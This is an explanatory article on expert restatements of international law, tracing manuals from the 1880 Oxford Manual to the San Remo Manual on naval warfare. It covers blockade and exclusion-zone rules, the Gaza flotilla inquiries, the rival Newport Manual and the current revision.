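# Expert restatements of law for new technology, from the San Remo Manual to AI

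## What expert restatements are and where their authority comes from

An expert restatement is a text in which specialists with no power to make law set out the existing law on a subject. In international law it is usually an expert manual. A group of lawyers, acting in a personal capacity, agrees on numbered rules and publishes them with explanatory notes. Such groups have written manuals on naval warfare, air warfare, cyber operations and military activities in space, and one on AI in warfare is in preparation. In the United States the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, does comparable work on domestic law, including civil liability. Many of these projects began because a technology was newer than the law that was supposed to govern it.

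Suppose enemy hackers enter a hospital's network during a war and encrypt the patient records, and the computers on the wards stop working. The hackers have damaged no building or machine, and technicians could restore everything with enough time. Similar attacks have already hit hospitals in countries at peace. *Cyber operations against medical facilities*, an analysis from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists ransomware attacks on a university hospital in Brno in 2020 and on Ireland's health service in 2021.

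The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war, date from 1949, before hospitals had computer networks. A lawyer advising on an attack on such a network could wait for a new treaty, conclude that the attack is legal because no treaty mentions it, or work out whether the existing wording covers it.

In *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, starts from the duty to "respect and protect" medical facilities, a duty that originates in the first Geneva Convention of 1864. Respecting a hospital means not unduly interfering with its work in any way, even if the interference only slows the staff down. The ICRC therefore concludes that disabling a hospital's computers or encrypting its records is unlawful, without having to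 decide whether the operation was an "attack", a word whose meaning in cyberspace lawyers dispute. A hospital can lose its protection, for instance if someone uses its computers to launch cyber operations against the enemy, but only after the enemy has given a warning and the hospital has ignored it.

The reasoning is hard to fault, but it is more limited than it may seem. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, points out in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that not every medical facility qualifies for this special protection. The ICRC is also not a legislature, so if a government read the duty differently, the ICRC could argue with it but not overrule it.

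### Who makes international law

States make international law, and no body has a general power to legislate for them. Article 38(1) of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the founding text of the United Nations' court for disputes between states, lists the law the court applies. The first source is treaties, which bind only the states that join them. The second is customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The third is general principles of law, which are ideas common to national legal systems, such as good faith.

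Customary law forms only when states generally behave in a certain way and do so believing that the law requires or permits it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments all over the world roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this practice is not customary law because no government thinks the law requires it.

In war, custom binds states that have not joined the relevant treaties. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main modern rules on targeting. But *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the Protocol's core rules on the conduct of hostilities as custom, which all states must follow. A project that the ICRC commissioned identified 161 customary rules of war, according to *Sources of International Humanitarian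 Law*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia. For a new technology, though, there is often little custom, because practice takes time to build up and governments are slow to state their legal views. In his lecture *Law Formation and Development*, Michael Schmitt, the American scholar who directed the best-known manuals on cyber operations, lists governments' hesitancy among the factors that shape the influence of outsiders.

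Article 38(1) mentions scholars only in paragraph (d), which directs the judges to "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations". "Publicist" is an old word for a scholar of public law. The judges may use these teachings, along with court decisions, as "subsidiary means" for determining what the rules are. Subsidiary means are evidence of law and have no binding force. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions from the UN's expert body on the development of international law, states that they "are not a source of international law". The Commission adopted the conclusions on first reading in April 2026, including criteria for deciding how much weight a piece of expert work deserves.

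The Peace Palace Library's research guide *Writings of Highly Qualified Publicists* gives a practical reason for mentioning scholars. At one time, only their books discussed particular customs and how they had emerged. A judge who wanted to know what navies did with captured fishing boats had to look in a treatise. In the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals*, Schmitt says that scholars have lost influence because states have since written much of the law into treaties, and because so much commentary now appears that readers struggle to tell the good from the bad. Courts still consult scholarly commentary occasionally, as Israel's Supreme Court did when it considered an expert manual on civil wars in its judgment on targeted killings.

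A restatement's claim that a rule exists therefore has only as much authority as the treaties, state practice and official positions behind it, plus whatever trust the reader places in the experts who sifted them. Schmitt, who has spent much of his career on these projects, holds that only states can authoritatively make and interpret international law.

### Rules, commentary and the line between "is" and "should be"

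Most manuals follow the same format. The experts adopt short numbered sentences, called black-letter rules, and under each one they print a commentary that gives the sources, explains the terms and records disagreements within the group. For example, Rule 131 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 manual on cyber operations, repeats the long-standing duty to respect and protect medical units, and the commentary gives the detail. The ICRC cites the commentary's fifth paragraph for the point that deliberately interfering with a hospital's work, such as by cutting its communications, breaches the duty, and the sixth for the obligation to take active steps to protect the hospital.

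Schmitt regards the commentary as more important than the black-letter rules, since it is where the experts deal with uncertainty. A reader who stops at the rules will also overestimate how much the experts agreed on, because a group can often agree on a rule by keeping it general and moving the disagreement into the commentary.

A restatement must describe the law as it is, which lawyers call *lex lata*, and not the law as someone thinks it should be, which they call *lex ferenda*. "Armies must not disable a hospital's computers" is, if the ICRC is right, a statement of *lex lata*. "Armies should never touch a civilian power grid" is a proposal, which is legitimate as long as the person making it does not present it as existing law. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1900 in *The Paquete Habana*, a case about Cuban fishing boats that the US Navy had seized. It said that courts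 consult jurists for evidence of what the law is, not for their speculations about what it ought to be.

Experts who want better law have a strong incentive to describe their proposals as existing law, because existing law binds everyone it covers and a proposal binds nobody. Schmitt counts this against giving manuals special weight, remarking that scholars sometimes seek "progressive development", meaning moving the law forward, when they are advancing their own views. A proposal can also become customary law if states act on it and come to accept it as binding, so a sentence that misstated the law when it was written may be correct thirty years later.

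### The rules of war that the manuals restate

Most of the manuals concern international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Five of its concepts recur, all of them in Additional Protocol I. Suppose a general wants to destroy an ammunition depot next to a block of flats.

The general must first decide whether the depot is a military objective. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The depot easily meets this test. A school does not unless snipers are using it, and it regains its protection when they leave.

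Distinction is the duty to direct operations only against military objectives, and never against civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander must also call off an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected beforehand, so unexpected civilian harm does not by itself prove a violation, and an unexpectedly low toll does not excuse a reckless order.

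Under the duty of precautions, a general preparing an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians in advance if circumstances allow. If two targets would yield a similar advantage, the general must pick the one whose destruction endangers civilians least.

Proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". If a military operation falls short of an attack, nobody has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, but a looser duty of "constant care" to spare civilians still applies. Biggio and Kastelic add that such an operation must also be directed at military objectives. The definition of an attack is usually easy to apply to shells and bombs but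 much harder to apply to software.

### Three kinds of gap

When people say that technology has outrun the law, they may mean one of three different things. Legal philosophers often explain such problems with the old example of a park byelaw that bans "vehicles", which is also useful here.

If an electric car drives through the gate, the ban clearly applies, even though the council wrote the byelaw when all cars burned petrol and no court has ruled on electric ones. The hospital with its encrypted records is a similar case, if the ICRC's reading of "respect" is sound. The law already covers such cases and has lacked only someone of standing to say so. The 2024 International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part, did so for the hospital when it called on warring parties to respect and protect medical services in their digital activities too.

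An electric scooter arrives next. The rule might allow it if the council wanted to keep out fumes and noise, but perhaps not if the council was worried about collisions with toddlers. Two sensible park keepers could disagree. Biggio and Kastelic describe a wartime equivalent, in which soldiers send malicious software into the control system of a power grid that feeds two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. The soldiers expect the software to delete data without causing physical damage. They must weigh the loss of the records if loss of function or data is enough to make the operation an "attack", but not if an "attack" requires physical harm. Of the 24 states that have mentioned the term in their official positions, twelve lean towards the broader reading and six towards the narrower. Liivoja calls the dispute "a textbook case of uncertainty"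 and attributes it to the technology rather than to loose drafting, because the words were clear enough until digital data became valuable.

Finally, a drone hovers over the picnickers and films them. It is not in the park, it may not be a vehicle, and the ban on vehicles was not meant to deal with cameras. The council has no rule for it and must write one. Air warfare was in roughly this position when the First World War began in 1914. According to the article *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare*, few treaty rules and little or no custom governed it. States had agreed in 1899 to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and in 1907 they renewed it until the close of a third peace conference that never met.

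A restatement can properly claim to state the law only where existing rules clearly cover the new technology, as with the electric car. Where the rules have more than one reasonable reading, as with the scooter, the experts can set out the readings, report how many of them hold each and argue for one, but the choice remains with states. Where no existing rule applies, as with the drone, there is nothing to restate, and any rule the experts offer is *lex ferenda* (the law as they think it should be), even if they label it existing law.

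Which kind of gap a case involves is often in dispute. A government that wants freedom to act will say that no rule exists. In *Ryuichi Shimoda et al*, decided in Tokyo in 1963, survivors and relatives sued the Japanese state over the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The government argued that the use of an atomic bomb could not have violated international law because no rule expressly prohibited it. The court disagreed and found the bombings unlawful under older rules, though it awarded no damages. States had guarded against the government's argument long before, in the Martens Clause in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention. Under this clause, as Diakonia explains, principles of humanity and of public conscience continue to govern cases that the written rules leave out. The clause makes it harder to claim that no law applies, but it gives very little help in deciding what a commander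 may do in a particular situation.

### Oxford 1880 and The Hague 1923

Expert restatement is older than the technologies it now covers. In 1874 governments drafted a declaration on the laws of war at Brussels but did not ratify it. The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, continued the work and on 9 September 1880, at Oxford, approved *The Laws of War on Land*, which lawyers call the Oxford Manual. Its preface could serve, with small changes, for most later manuals. The members did not propose a treaty because they thought one would be "premature or at least very difficult to obtain". They had sought no innovations and had codified accepted ideas, though only "so far as this has appeared allowable and practicable", which left them some discretion. They offered governments a basis for national legislation and attached short statements of reasons to the articles,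 an early form of commentary.

The Manual already had to address new technology. Armies had begun to use balloons to observe and carry messages, and an enemy could be tempted to shoot captured balloonists as spies. The Institute of International Law classed captured balloonists as prisoners of war. It also required attackers to spare hospitals as far as possible in a bombardment, provided that the defenders had marked them with visible signs and were not using them for defence.

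Only Argentina and Serbia adopted the Manual as national law. It had a larger effect through the regulations on land warfare that governments annexed to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. George B. Davis, an American army lawyer, wrote that these regulations came "in great part" from the Institute's text (Davis, in *Working Memoranda*). Schmitt divides the credit between the Manual and the Brussels draft, which seems fairer, as the Institute had built on Brussels. The Nuremberg Tribunal and the International Court of Justice later recognised the regulations as customary law. Rules that scholars had written down in 1880 therefore came to bind every state because governments put them into a treaty and then behaved as though they were bound.

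The 1923 rules on air warfare began differently. The 1922 Washington Conference on the Limitation of Armaments set up a Commission of Jurists to consider whether existing law still sufficed for new methods of attack. Governments chose the members and gave them material. In a letter printed in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1923*, the acting Secretary of War, Wainwright, forwarded a draft set of air rules that army representatives had prepared. The jurists met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. Their text, *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy* (1923), covered radio in its first part and aircraft in its second. Much of the second part was new because there was little existing law on air war to collect.

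No state ever ratified the 1923 Hague Rules. Yet the ICRC now says that large parts of them are considered customary law binding on everyone, and it singles out two points as crucial, the distinction between military and other aircraft and the prohibition on bombing anything except military objectives. The Assembly of the League of Nations repeated that prohibition in a 1938 resolution, and the Tokyo court that heard the Shimoda case listed the 1923 draft among the instruments it examined. Although the draft helped shape what lawyers later accepted as law, it did not stop air forces on both sides of the Second World War from bombing cities on an enormous scale.

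### Fewer treaties, more manuals

For some decades after 1970, states wrote a good deal of new IHL themselves. They adopted the Additional Protocols in 1977, a convention on certain conventional weapons in 1980, a protocol on cultural property in 1999 and a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Since then they have adopted almost none. The main possible exception is the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have not joined. Liivoja reports that several panels at a 2026 conference on cyber conflict shared the view that broader treaty reform in IHL is unrealistic for now. Liivoja is more hopeful about one narrow change, a "digital emblem" that would mark a hospital's servers and data as the red cross marks its roof. States could adopt it by a simplified procedure because it would signal existing protection without adding any.

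Manuals have multiplied over the same years. Expert groups produced two of the modern type before 2008, on naval warfare in 1994 and on civil wars in 2006. At least eight have appeared since, on air and missile warfare, cyber operations (twice), peace operations, military space operations and other subjects. The timing alone does not prove that manuals are a substitute for treaties, because cyber operations and the growing military use of space would have led lawyers to write about them anyway. Schmitt, however, thinks that scholars are filling a gap left by states. He would prefer governments to take the lead on novel questions, but says they often fail to do the detailed legal analysis that a firm position requires.

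## The San Remo Manual on naval warfare

In June 1994 a group of lawyers and naval officers that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law had convened finished its *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*. It is named after the Italian town where the Institute, an independent body that teaches and promotes IHL, is based. The manual has 183 numbered paragraphs, and a commentary called the Explanation followed in 1995. Most later manuals follow its form.

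### Naval law before 1994

The treaties on fighting at sea were old. In 1907 governments adopted conventions at The Hague on mines, bombardment from the sea, the capture of merchant ships and the duties of neutrals. In 1909 the main naval powers signed the London Declaration on blockade and neutral trade, but no government ratified it. A 1936 text on submarine warfare forbade warships from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship had persistently refused to stop or had resisted a search. These rules were written for captains who could see a ship, signal to it and send a boarding party. A captain normally aimed to capture the ship and bring it before a prize court, a national court that decided whether the captor could keep the ship or its cargo.

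In both world wars submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and after 1945 lawyers could not agree on how much of the old law had survived. Louise Doswald-Beck (1995), in *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, reported that lawyers generally considered the 1936 text to be technically in force "but of doubtful effectiveness". Doswald-Beck, then at the ICRC, coordinated the drafting of the Manual and edited it.

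Governments could have settled the matter when they negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, but the naval powers did not want a conference on land warfare to change the law of naval warfare unintentionally. Under Article 49, the Protocol's targeting rules apply to war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land, and to attacks from the sea on targets ashore. Attacks on ships in mid-ocean, such as tankers, remained under the older law.

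Meanwhile navies had acquired missiles that could hit a ship beyond the horizon. A crew that fires one cannot see its target or put the passengers into lifeboats. In 1982 states adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gave coastal countries rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and confirmed rights of passage through straits and island chains. The convention was written for peacetime and did not specify whether a battle among a neutral country's oil platforms was lawful.

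In a 1986 resolution quoted in Doswald-Beck's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflict at Sea* (1995), the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent called for the "reaffirmation and clarification" of parts of the law of naval warfare and appealed to governments to coordinate their efforts. No treaty followed, but the experts began meeting the next year.

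### How the experts worked

A preliminary meeting in San Remo in 1987 reviewed the law, and a second in Madrid in 1988 decided on a manual. The group then met once a year, in Bochum, Toulon, Bergen, Ottawa, Geneva and finally Livorno, where it adopted the text. It had 57 participants and 95 associated experts and observers, but about a dozen people formed the core, and the others came when the topic or the host institution suited them. According to Doswald-Beck, about a third of the participants were academics and the rest were government officials. All of them attended in a personal capacity, so what the officials said did not bind their governments, though they knew well what their governments would accept.

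Before each meeting, a rapporteur wrote a long report on one part of the law, with proposed rules. "Mini-rapporteurs", usually one for each chapter, summarised the other participants' written comments and suggested changes to the rapporteur's wording. All the participants then debated the result at the meeting. William Fenrick, a Canadian military lawyer, reported on which ships were legitimate targets, and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor who later became one of the Manual's main critics, reported on searching and capturing ships. In 1990 the participants decided to add a commentary, which the rapporteurs wrote.

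The project had no proper budget. Employers paid the expenses of many participants, but some academics needed help with theirs. For the 1991 meeting in Norway, the organisers collected money from the Norwegian Red Cross and the Norwegian Shipowners' Association, and a naval base provided services in kind.

The introductory note to the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), as printed in the ICRC's journal, describes the Manual as a "contemporary restatement" and adds that a few provisions "might be considered progressive developments in the law". The numbered paragraphs don't show which provisions these are, so a naval officer who has only the rules cannot tell settled law from the experts' proposed developments. The Institute's web page for the *Sanremo manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* makes this harder by describing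 the whole text as "a codification of customary international law", without mentioning the exceptions.

Existing law covered some new technology with little change. Paragraph 78 requires navies to use missiles and projectiles, "including those with over-the-horizon capabilities", in line with the ordinary rules on distinguishing targets. The experts thus confirmed that this existing duty still applies when the target is beyond the horizon. They had more choices to make in the rules on exclusion zones and blockades.

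### Exclusion zones

On 28 April 1982, during the Falklands War, the British government announced a zone around the islands in which it would regard any ship or aircraft without British permission, military or civil, as hostile and liable to attack. Taken literally, this would have let British forces sink a neutral freighter carrying grain merely for being there. Heintschel von Heinegg, writing in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), calls it an impermissible "free-fire zone" when taken at face value. Germany had declared zones of this kind in both world wars, and the Nuremberg judges held that sinking neutral ships without warning inside them had violated the 1936 rules.

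The San Remo Manual accepts such zones "as an exceptional measure" and attaches conditions. Paragraph 105 contains the main principle, that a state at war cannot escape its duties under IHL by declaring a zone. Under paragraph 106, the same law applies inside and outside the zone, which must be no larger, and last no longer, than military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The state must announce the zone's location, duration and restrictions, respect neutral countries' rights to use the sea, and provide safe passage where the zone seriously obstructs access to neutral ports.

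The freighter therefore keeps its protection when it crosses the line. A commander may be more suspicious of a ship that ignores a published warning, but still needs grounds to think it is a military objective before attacking. Here the experts were applying existing law, since nobody had ever agreed that a proclamation could turn civilians into targets. The limits on a zone's size and duration and the duty to provide passage were closer to a new code of conduct, because states had adopted the practice without agreeing on any rules. Doswald-Beck records that the participants dropped the phrase "exclusion zone" because it suggested that a navy was allowed to close an area of sea completely, and settled on "zone" after rejecting several alternatives.

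### Blockade and paragraph 102

A navy blockades an enemy coast by preventing all ships, including neutral ones, from reaching or leaving it. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law traces the rules to the 1856 Declaration of Paris and the first 21 articles of the London Declaration. The blockading state had to announce the blockade, actually enforce it, apply it equally to the ships of all nations and leave neutral ports open. Paragraphs 93 to 101 of the Manual repeat these requirements with little change. The requirements chiefly protect neutral shipowners, who need to know where they may sail. They do very little for people who run out of food in the blockaded country, although blockades and the seizure of cargoes did more harm to civilians in the world wars than shelling from the sea.

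The first part of paragraph 102 prohibits a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve civilians or deny them other things essential for survival. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I similarly bans starvation of civilians as a method of warfare, but the manual's rule is easier to evade because a government that wants both to starve a city and to keep out weapons has more than one purpose.

The second part of paragraph 102 prohibits a blockade, whatever its purpose, if the expected damage to the civilian population is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an island state imports both its wheat and its missiles through one harbour. An admiral planning to close the harbour would have to estimate the resulting hunger and illness and weigh them against the military value of stopping the missiles. Even if the blockade passes this test, paragraph 103 requires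 the navy to let food through when civilians are short of it. The navy may search the cargo, and a neutral intermediary or a humanitarian organisation such as the ICRC must supervise the distribution. Under paragraph 104, the navy must also let medical supplies through.

The second part takes its wording from the proportionality rule, but the experts extended what the rule covers. In the Protocol it applies only to attacks, and a blockade may involve no violence if every ship turns back. "Damage to the civilian population" is also looser than the Protocol's wording and seems to include hunger. The experts knew that the Protocol did not cover this. Fenrick had reported to the 1989 meeting that its targeting rules did not strictly apply to targets at sea, but that some of its concepts might be suitable for naval law. Paragraph 102 was therefore part restatement and part proposal, and governments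 had to decide whether to treat it as law.

### What governments took from it

States took a good deal from the San Remo Manual. Peter Rowe (1997) reports in *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, a review in the ICRC's journal, that in 1995 the Red Cross and Red Crescent conference urged states to write naval manuals and to take the San Remo provisions into account "whenever possible". Doswald-Beck notes that the discussions had influenced Germany's 1992 manual even before the final text was ready. Heintschel von Heinegg (2006) reported in *The Current State of the Law of Naval Warfare* that a considerable number of states had by then put most of the rules into their own manuals or naval instructions. The ICRC left naval warfare out of its study of customary IHL because it considered the Manual's coverage of the subject good enough.

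Canada's 2001 manual on the law of armed conflict repeats both parts of paragraph 102 of the San Remo Manual almost word for word. Britain's 2004 manual also includes them, and it follows the San Remo Manual closely on precautions in attack. Both governments thus adopted the San Remo Manual's boldest rule on blockade as a description of their own obligations, which is the strongest form of acceptance a manual can receive short of a treaty.

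On another point, though, governments adopted the same wording but interpreted it differently. Paragraph 60 lists conduct that "may render" an enemy merchant ship a military objective, including sailing in a convoy with warships or refusing an order to stop. The Manual does not make clear whether a ship on the list must also pass the general test for military objectives. Britain added the phrase "depending on the circumstances", so its officers must apply the general test each time, and Denmark takes a similar line. The Norwegian and US Defense Department manuals treat conduct such as resisting a search as enough. New Zealand reasons that a ship clearly resisting a blockade passes the general test, because destroying it keeps the blockade effective, but that merely changing course to escape is not clear resistance.

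The United States, which had the most powerful navy, also kept a broader definition of a target. Its naval handbook included merchant ships that support the enemy's "war-sustaining" effort. Doswald-Beck cites the Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven's objection that the term could cover virtually every activity in the enemy country. The San Remo experts included only ships that contribute effectively to military action.

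Heintschel von Heinegg also reported in 2006 that more and more naval operators and lawyers were calling parts of the Manual outdated, especially those on blockades and zones. He thought much of the criticism arose because officers were mistakenly applying rules written for wars between states to counter-terrorism searches and embargoes, which have a separate legal basis. But he agreed that some provisions might no longer match practice and that others were ambiguous enough to mislead.

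### The Gaza flotilla

The Manual received its most public test in 2010. Israel had declared a naval blockade of the Gaza Strip in January 2009. Before dawn on 31 May, 72 nautical miles from land, Israeli forces boarded six ships carrying passengers and humanitarian supplies to Gaza. Nine passengers died. The main UN report, *Report of the Secretary-General's Panel of Inquiry* (Palmer, Uribe and colleagues, 2011), opens with these facts.

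Israel itself brought the Manual into the argument. Within weeks, the Al-Zaytouna Centre (2010), a research institute in Beirut, published an analysis noting that Israel had invoked both the law of blockade and the Manual. The Centre concluded that the law of armed conflict, not the law on policing, had to govern the case. After Israel invoked the Manual, every inquiry had to deal with it.

The Israeli government set up a commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge, to examine whether the blockade complied with international law. The first part of its report, *The Public Commission to Examine the Maritime Incident of 31 May 2010*, appeared in January 2011 and assessed the blockade against the Manual's criteria. As The Jerusalem Post reported, the commission found no violation, accepting that the blockade was meant to limit Hamas's ability to take military action and that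 Israel was working with the Palestinian Authority and aid organisations to prevent starvation.

Former New Zealand prime minister Geoffrey Palmer chaired the UN panel, which also had Israeli and Turkish members. It found the blockade lawful but the force used in the boarding excessive and unreasonable. In its recommendations, which the legal website Dipublico reprints, the panel wrote that states must respect customary law on blockades and that the Manual "provides a useful reference in identifying those rules". It thus treated the Manual as a subsidiary means of determining the law.

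The legal conclusion then depended almost entirely on how much harm to count. Palmer and colleagues examined the blockade separately from Israel's restrictions at the land crossings. Gaza had no port that could handle large cargoes, so in their view closing the sea had taken little from civilians, while small boats could have brought in weapons. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council, whose report the ICRC excerpts in *Israel, Blockade of Gaza and the Flotilla Incident*, considered the closure as a whole. It concluded that the blockade was doing disproportionate damage to civilians and that Israel's policy amounted to collective punishment. After the Palmer report came out, a group of independent UN experts objected that the panel had not treated the blockade as an integral part of the closure policy, in a statement that the human rights organisation Al Mezan (2011) republished.

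The 1994 San Remo Manual gives no guidance on how to assess a blockade when the same government has also closed the land routes. Paragraph 102 requires comparing a blockade's harm to civilians with its military advantage, but a government that closes both routes can make each closure look harmless by pointing to the other. The more persuasive reading seems to be that civilians' actual situation matters, including shortages that other measures have already caused, because losing a shipment does more harm to people who have no other source of supply. But the text does not settle the question, and lawyers who quote it accurately could reach opposite results.

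Turkey argued that Israel could not rely on any of the Manual's blockade provisions. The contents of the Turkish National Commission of Inquiry's report include a section on this and another on Israel's "inconsistent and inequitable position on the nature of the conflict". Yet in the text that Hürriyet published, the commission itself cited the Manual to argue that ships on humanitarian missions are exempt from attack. It left out the condition in paragraph 47 that the warring parties must have agreed to give such ships safe conduct. Paragraph 48 also removes the exemption from a ship that refuses inspection or ignores an order to stop.

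Turkey's point about the nature of the conflict was stronger. The right to blockade developed in wars between states, and Gaza was not generally recognised as a state. The Explanation states that the experts wrote the rules primarily for international conflicts but deliberately left this out of paragraph 1, so as not to discourage anyone from applying them in civil wars. The decision was humane, but it had an awkward side effect for blockades. A rule that protects shipwrecked sailors can safely be extended to any conflict, whereas the blockade rules also give a navy power to stop neutral ships on the open sea.

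According to BICOM, a British pro-Israel organisation, the Turkel Commission avoided the difficulty by finding that the conflict with Hamas was international. The Palmer panel reasoned that the fighting had the features of an international conflict. *Blockade, International Armed Conflict, and the Palmer Report* (2011), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris by a contributor who had earlier questioned the blockade, denies that the panel refuted him. It points to the panel's discussion of the traditional link between blockades and international conflicts.

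The same argument returned in 2025 when Israel stopped another flotilla. The Media Line's *Gaza Flotilla Rekindles Legal Debate Over Blockade, Maritime Rights, and Civilian Protections* treated the San Remo Manual as central to the dispute, along with the Law of the Sea Convention, which forbids interference with ships on the high seas in peacetime. Whether a lawyer starts with the Manual or the Convention still depends largely on whether the lawyer thinks a blockade of Gaza is legally possible.

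### The Newport Manual

Some members of the group that began revising the San Remo Manual in 2019 disliked the slow pace and the tight limits on changing the black-letter rules, according to Heintschel von Heinegg, who was one of them. They left and wrote their own text, the *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, published in 2023. A second edition followed in 2025. It had nine authors, eight peer reviewers and two observers, and took little more than two years. It reads more like a textbook than a manual. Since it has no black-letter rules that need unanimous consent, the editors can revise it whenever practice changes.

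Critics reject the second part of paragraph 102, which applies the proportionality rule to blockades, as a statement of customary law. They argue that the rule does not apply because the law has never treated a blockade, a method of warfare, as an attack. The history of Additional Protocol I supports them, because naval powers insisted on the words "on land" in Article 49 partly to keep blockades out of the new rules. A group of experts could not create in 1994 a rule that governments had refused to adopt in 1977.

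The case for paragraph 102 also begins with Article 49, whose rules apply to sea warfare that "may affect" civilians on land. The German lawyer Elmar Rauch argued in the 1980s that this must include blockades, which have affected civilians on land far more than naval guns have. The French scholar Henri Meyrowitz replied that one vague sentence could not have overturned a body of law that the delegates had expressly meant to leave unchanged. Defenders of the paragraph can also argue from a principle broader than the treaty text that it would be strange if a commander had to count the civilians a shell might kill but could ignore a much larger number whom a blockade might kill slowly.

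The Newport argument is the stronger one on the law as it stood in 1994, because the experts extended a rule to a situation that governments had chosen not to regulate. But customary law can change, and governments have acted since. Britain and Canada included the paragraph in their military manuals, and an Israeli state commission assessed Israel's own blockade under it. These are statements by governments, or by bodies they appointed, about what they think the law requires, and anyone who holds the Newport view needs a reason to discount them. A sentence in a military manual is weaker evidence than a navy changing or abandoning a blockade because of the rule, so there is some evidence of a new customary rule, but not much.

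The Newport Manual also differs from the San Remo Manual on the marine environment. Paragraph 11 of the San Remo Manual encourages warring states to agree not to fight in areas with fragile ecosystems or endangered species, and paragraph 44 prohibits wanton damage to the natural environment that military necessity does not justify. The Newport Manual treats both as aspirations, not custom. Heintschel von Heinegg traces paragraph 11 to the Law of the Sea Convention, whose environmental duty, he says, does not bind states at war. He considers it "far from settled" that the prohibition in paragraph 44 has become custom. The Newport Manual recognises only the prohibitions in specific treaties, and only for states that have joined them. One of these is the ban in Additional Protocol I on methods of war expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature, a much higher threshold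 than paragraph 44 sets.

The objection is weak against paragraph 11, which only asks states to consider an agreement. It is stronger against paragraph 44, which is worded as a prohibition. Rowe, a supporter, noted in 1997 that this rule seemed much broader than the rules for land warfare. He defended it on the grounds that the Manual aimed to set out custom "along with its progressive development" and that few people would disagree with a ban on wanton damage. These are good reasons to adopt such a rule, but they do not show that states had already adopted it.

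The two groups also disagree about new technology. The San Remo definition of a warship, in paragraph 13, includes a crew under military discipline, and under the law of naval warfare only warships may attack, search or capture other vessels. Navies now use boats with nobody on board. At an online meeting of the update group, many experts opposed classing certain unmanned craft as warships, a position that would bar those craft from combat. The Newport Manual lets each state designate an unmanned vessel as a warship. It argues that the definition goes back to 1856, when governments abolished privateering (licensing private ships to fight), and that the concern then was whether officers could keep crews under discipline, not how many sailors were on board. The definition's wording favours the objectors, but its purpose favours the Newport position.

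The Newport critics have also found plain mistakes. Paragraph 13 defines "auxiliary aircraft", a category that Heintschel von Heinegg says does not exist. Paragraphs 3 to 6 suggest that the law on self-defence limits what a navy may do in battle, which he attributes to the British government's position in the 1980s. Britain had justified its Falklands zone as self-defence and had argued that Iran and Iraq had no right to search merchant ships because their self-defence did not require it. He expects the revised San Remo Manual to drop these paragraphs.

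For nearly thirty years, naval lawyers could treat the San Remo Manual as the common view of specialists. Now a government that wants fewer restrictions on its blockade can cite the Newport Manual against governments that cite San Remo to condemn the blockade.

### The update

The revision that the Newport authors abandoned began in 2019, stopped during the pandemic and ran out of money in 2023. In December 2024 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Statement Launching the drafting phase of the Project* announced its restart with support from the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross, which is helping to raise funds and provide a secretariat. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC leads a new drafting committee, and the Institute planned to review the group's membership to improve its gender and geographic balance.

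The drafting committee's main task is to revise the commentary, not the rules, which suggests that the limits Heintschel von Heinegg complained about still apply. Keeping the rules as they are avoids confusion, because dozens of military manuals quote the 1994 paragraphs. If the experts reword one, every government that copied it will have to ask whether the law has changed or only the wording. But a disputed rule such as paragraph 102 may then stay unchanged, with longer commentary.

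The experts met in San Remo in September 2025. More than 50 are taking part, along with observer organisations. One observer, the IMRF, is an international federation of sea rescue services that wants clearer protection for rescuers in war. The agenda includes unmanned systems, long-range targeting and cyber warfare. The Institute aims to finish during 2027. The University of Adelaide's *Update to the San Remo Manual*, by one of the research teams, gives 2028 as the likely date and describes the 1994 text as "at times self-contradictory or unclear".

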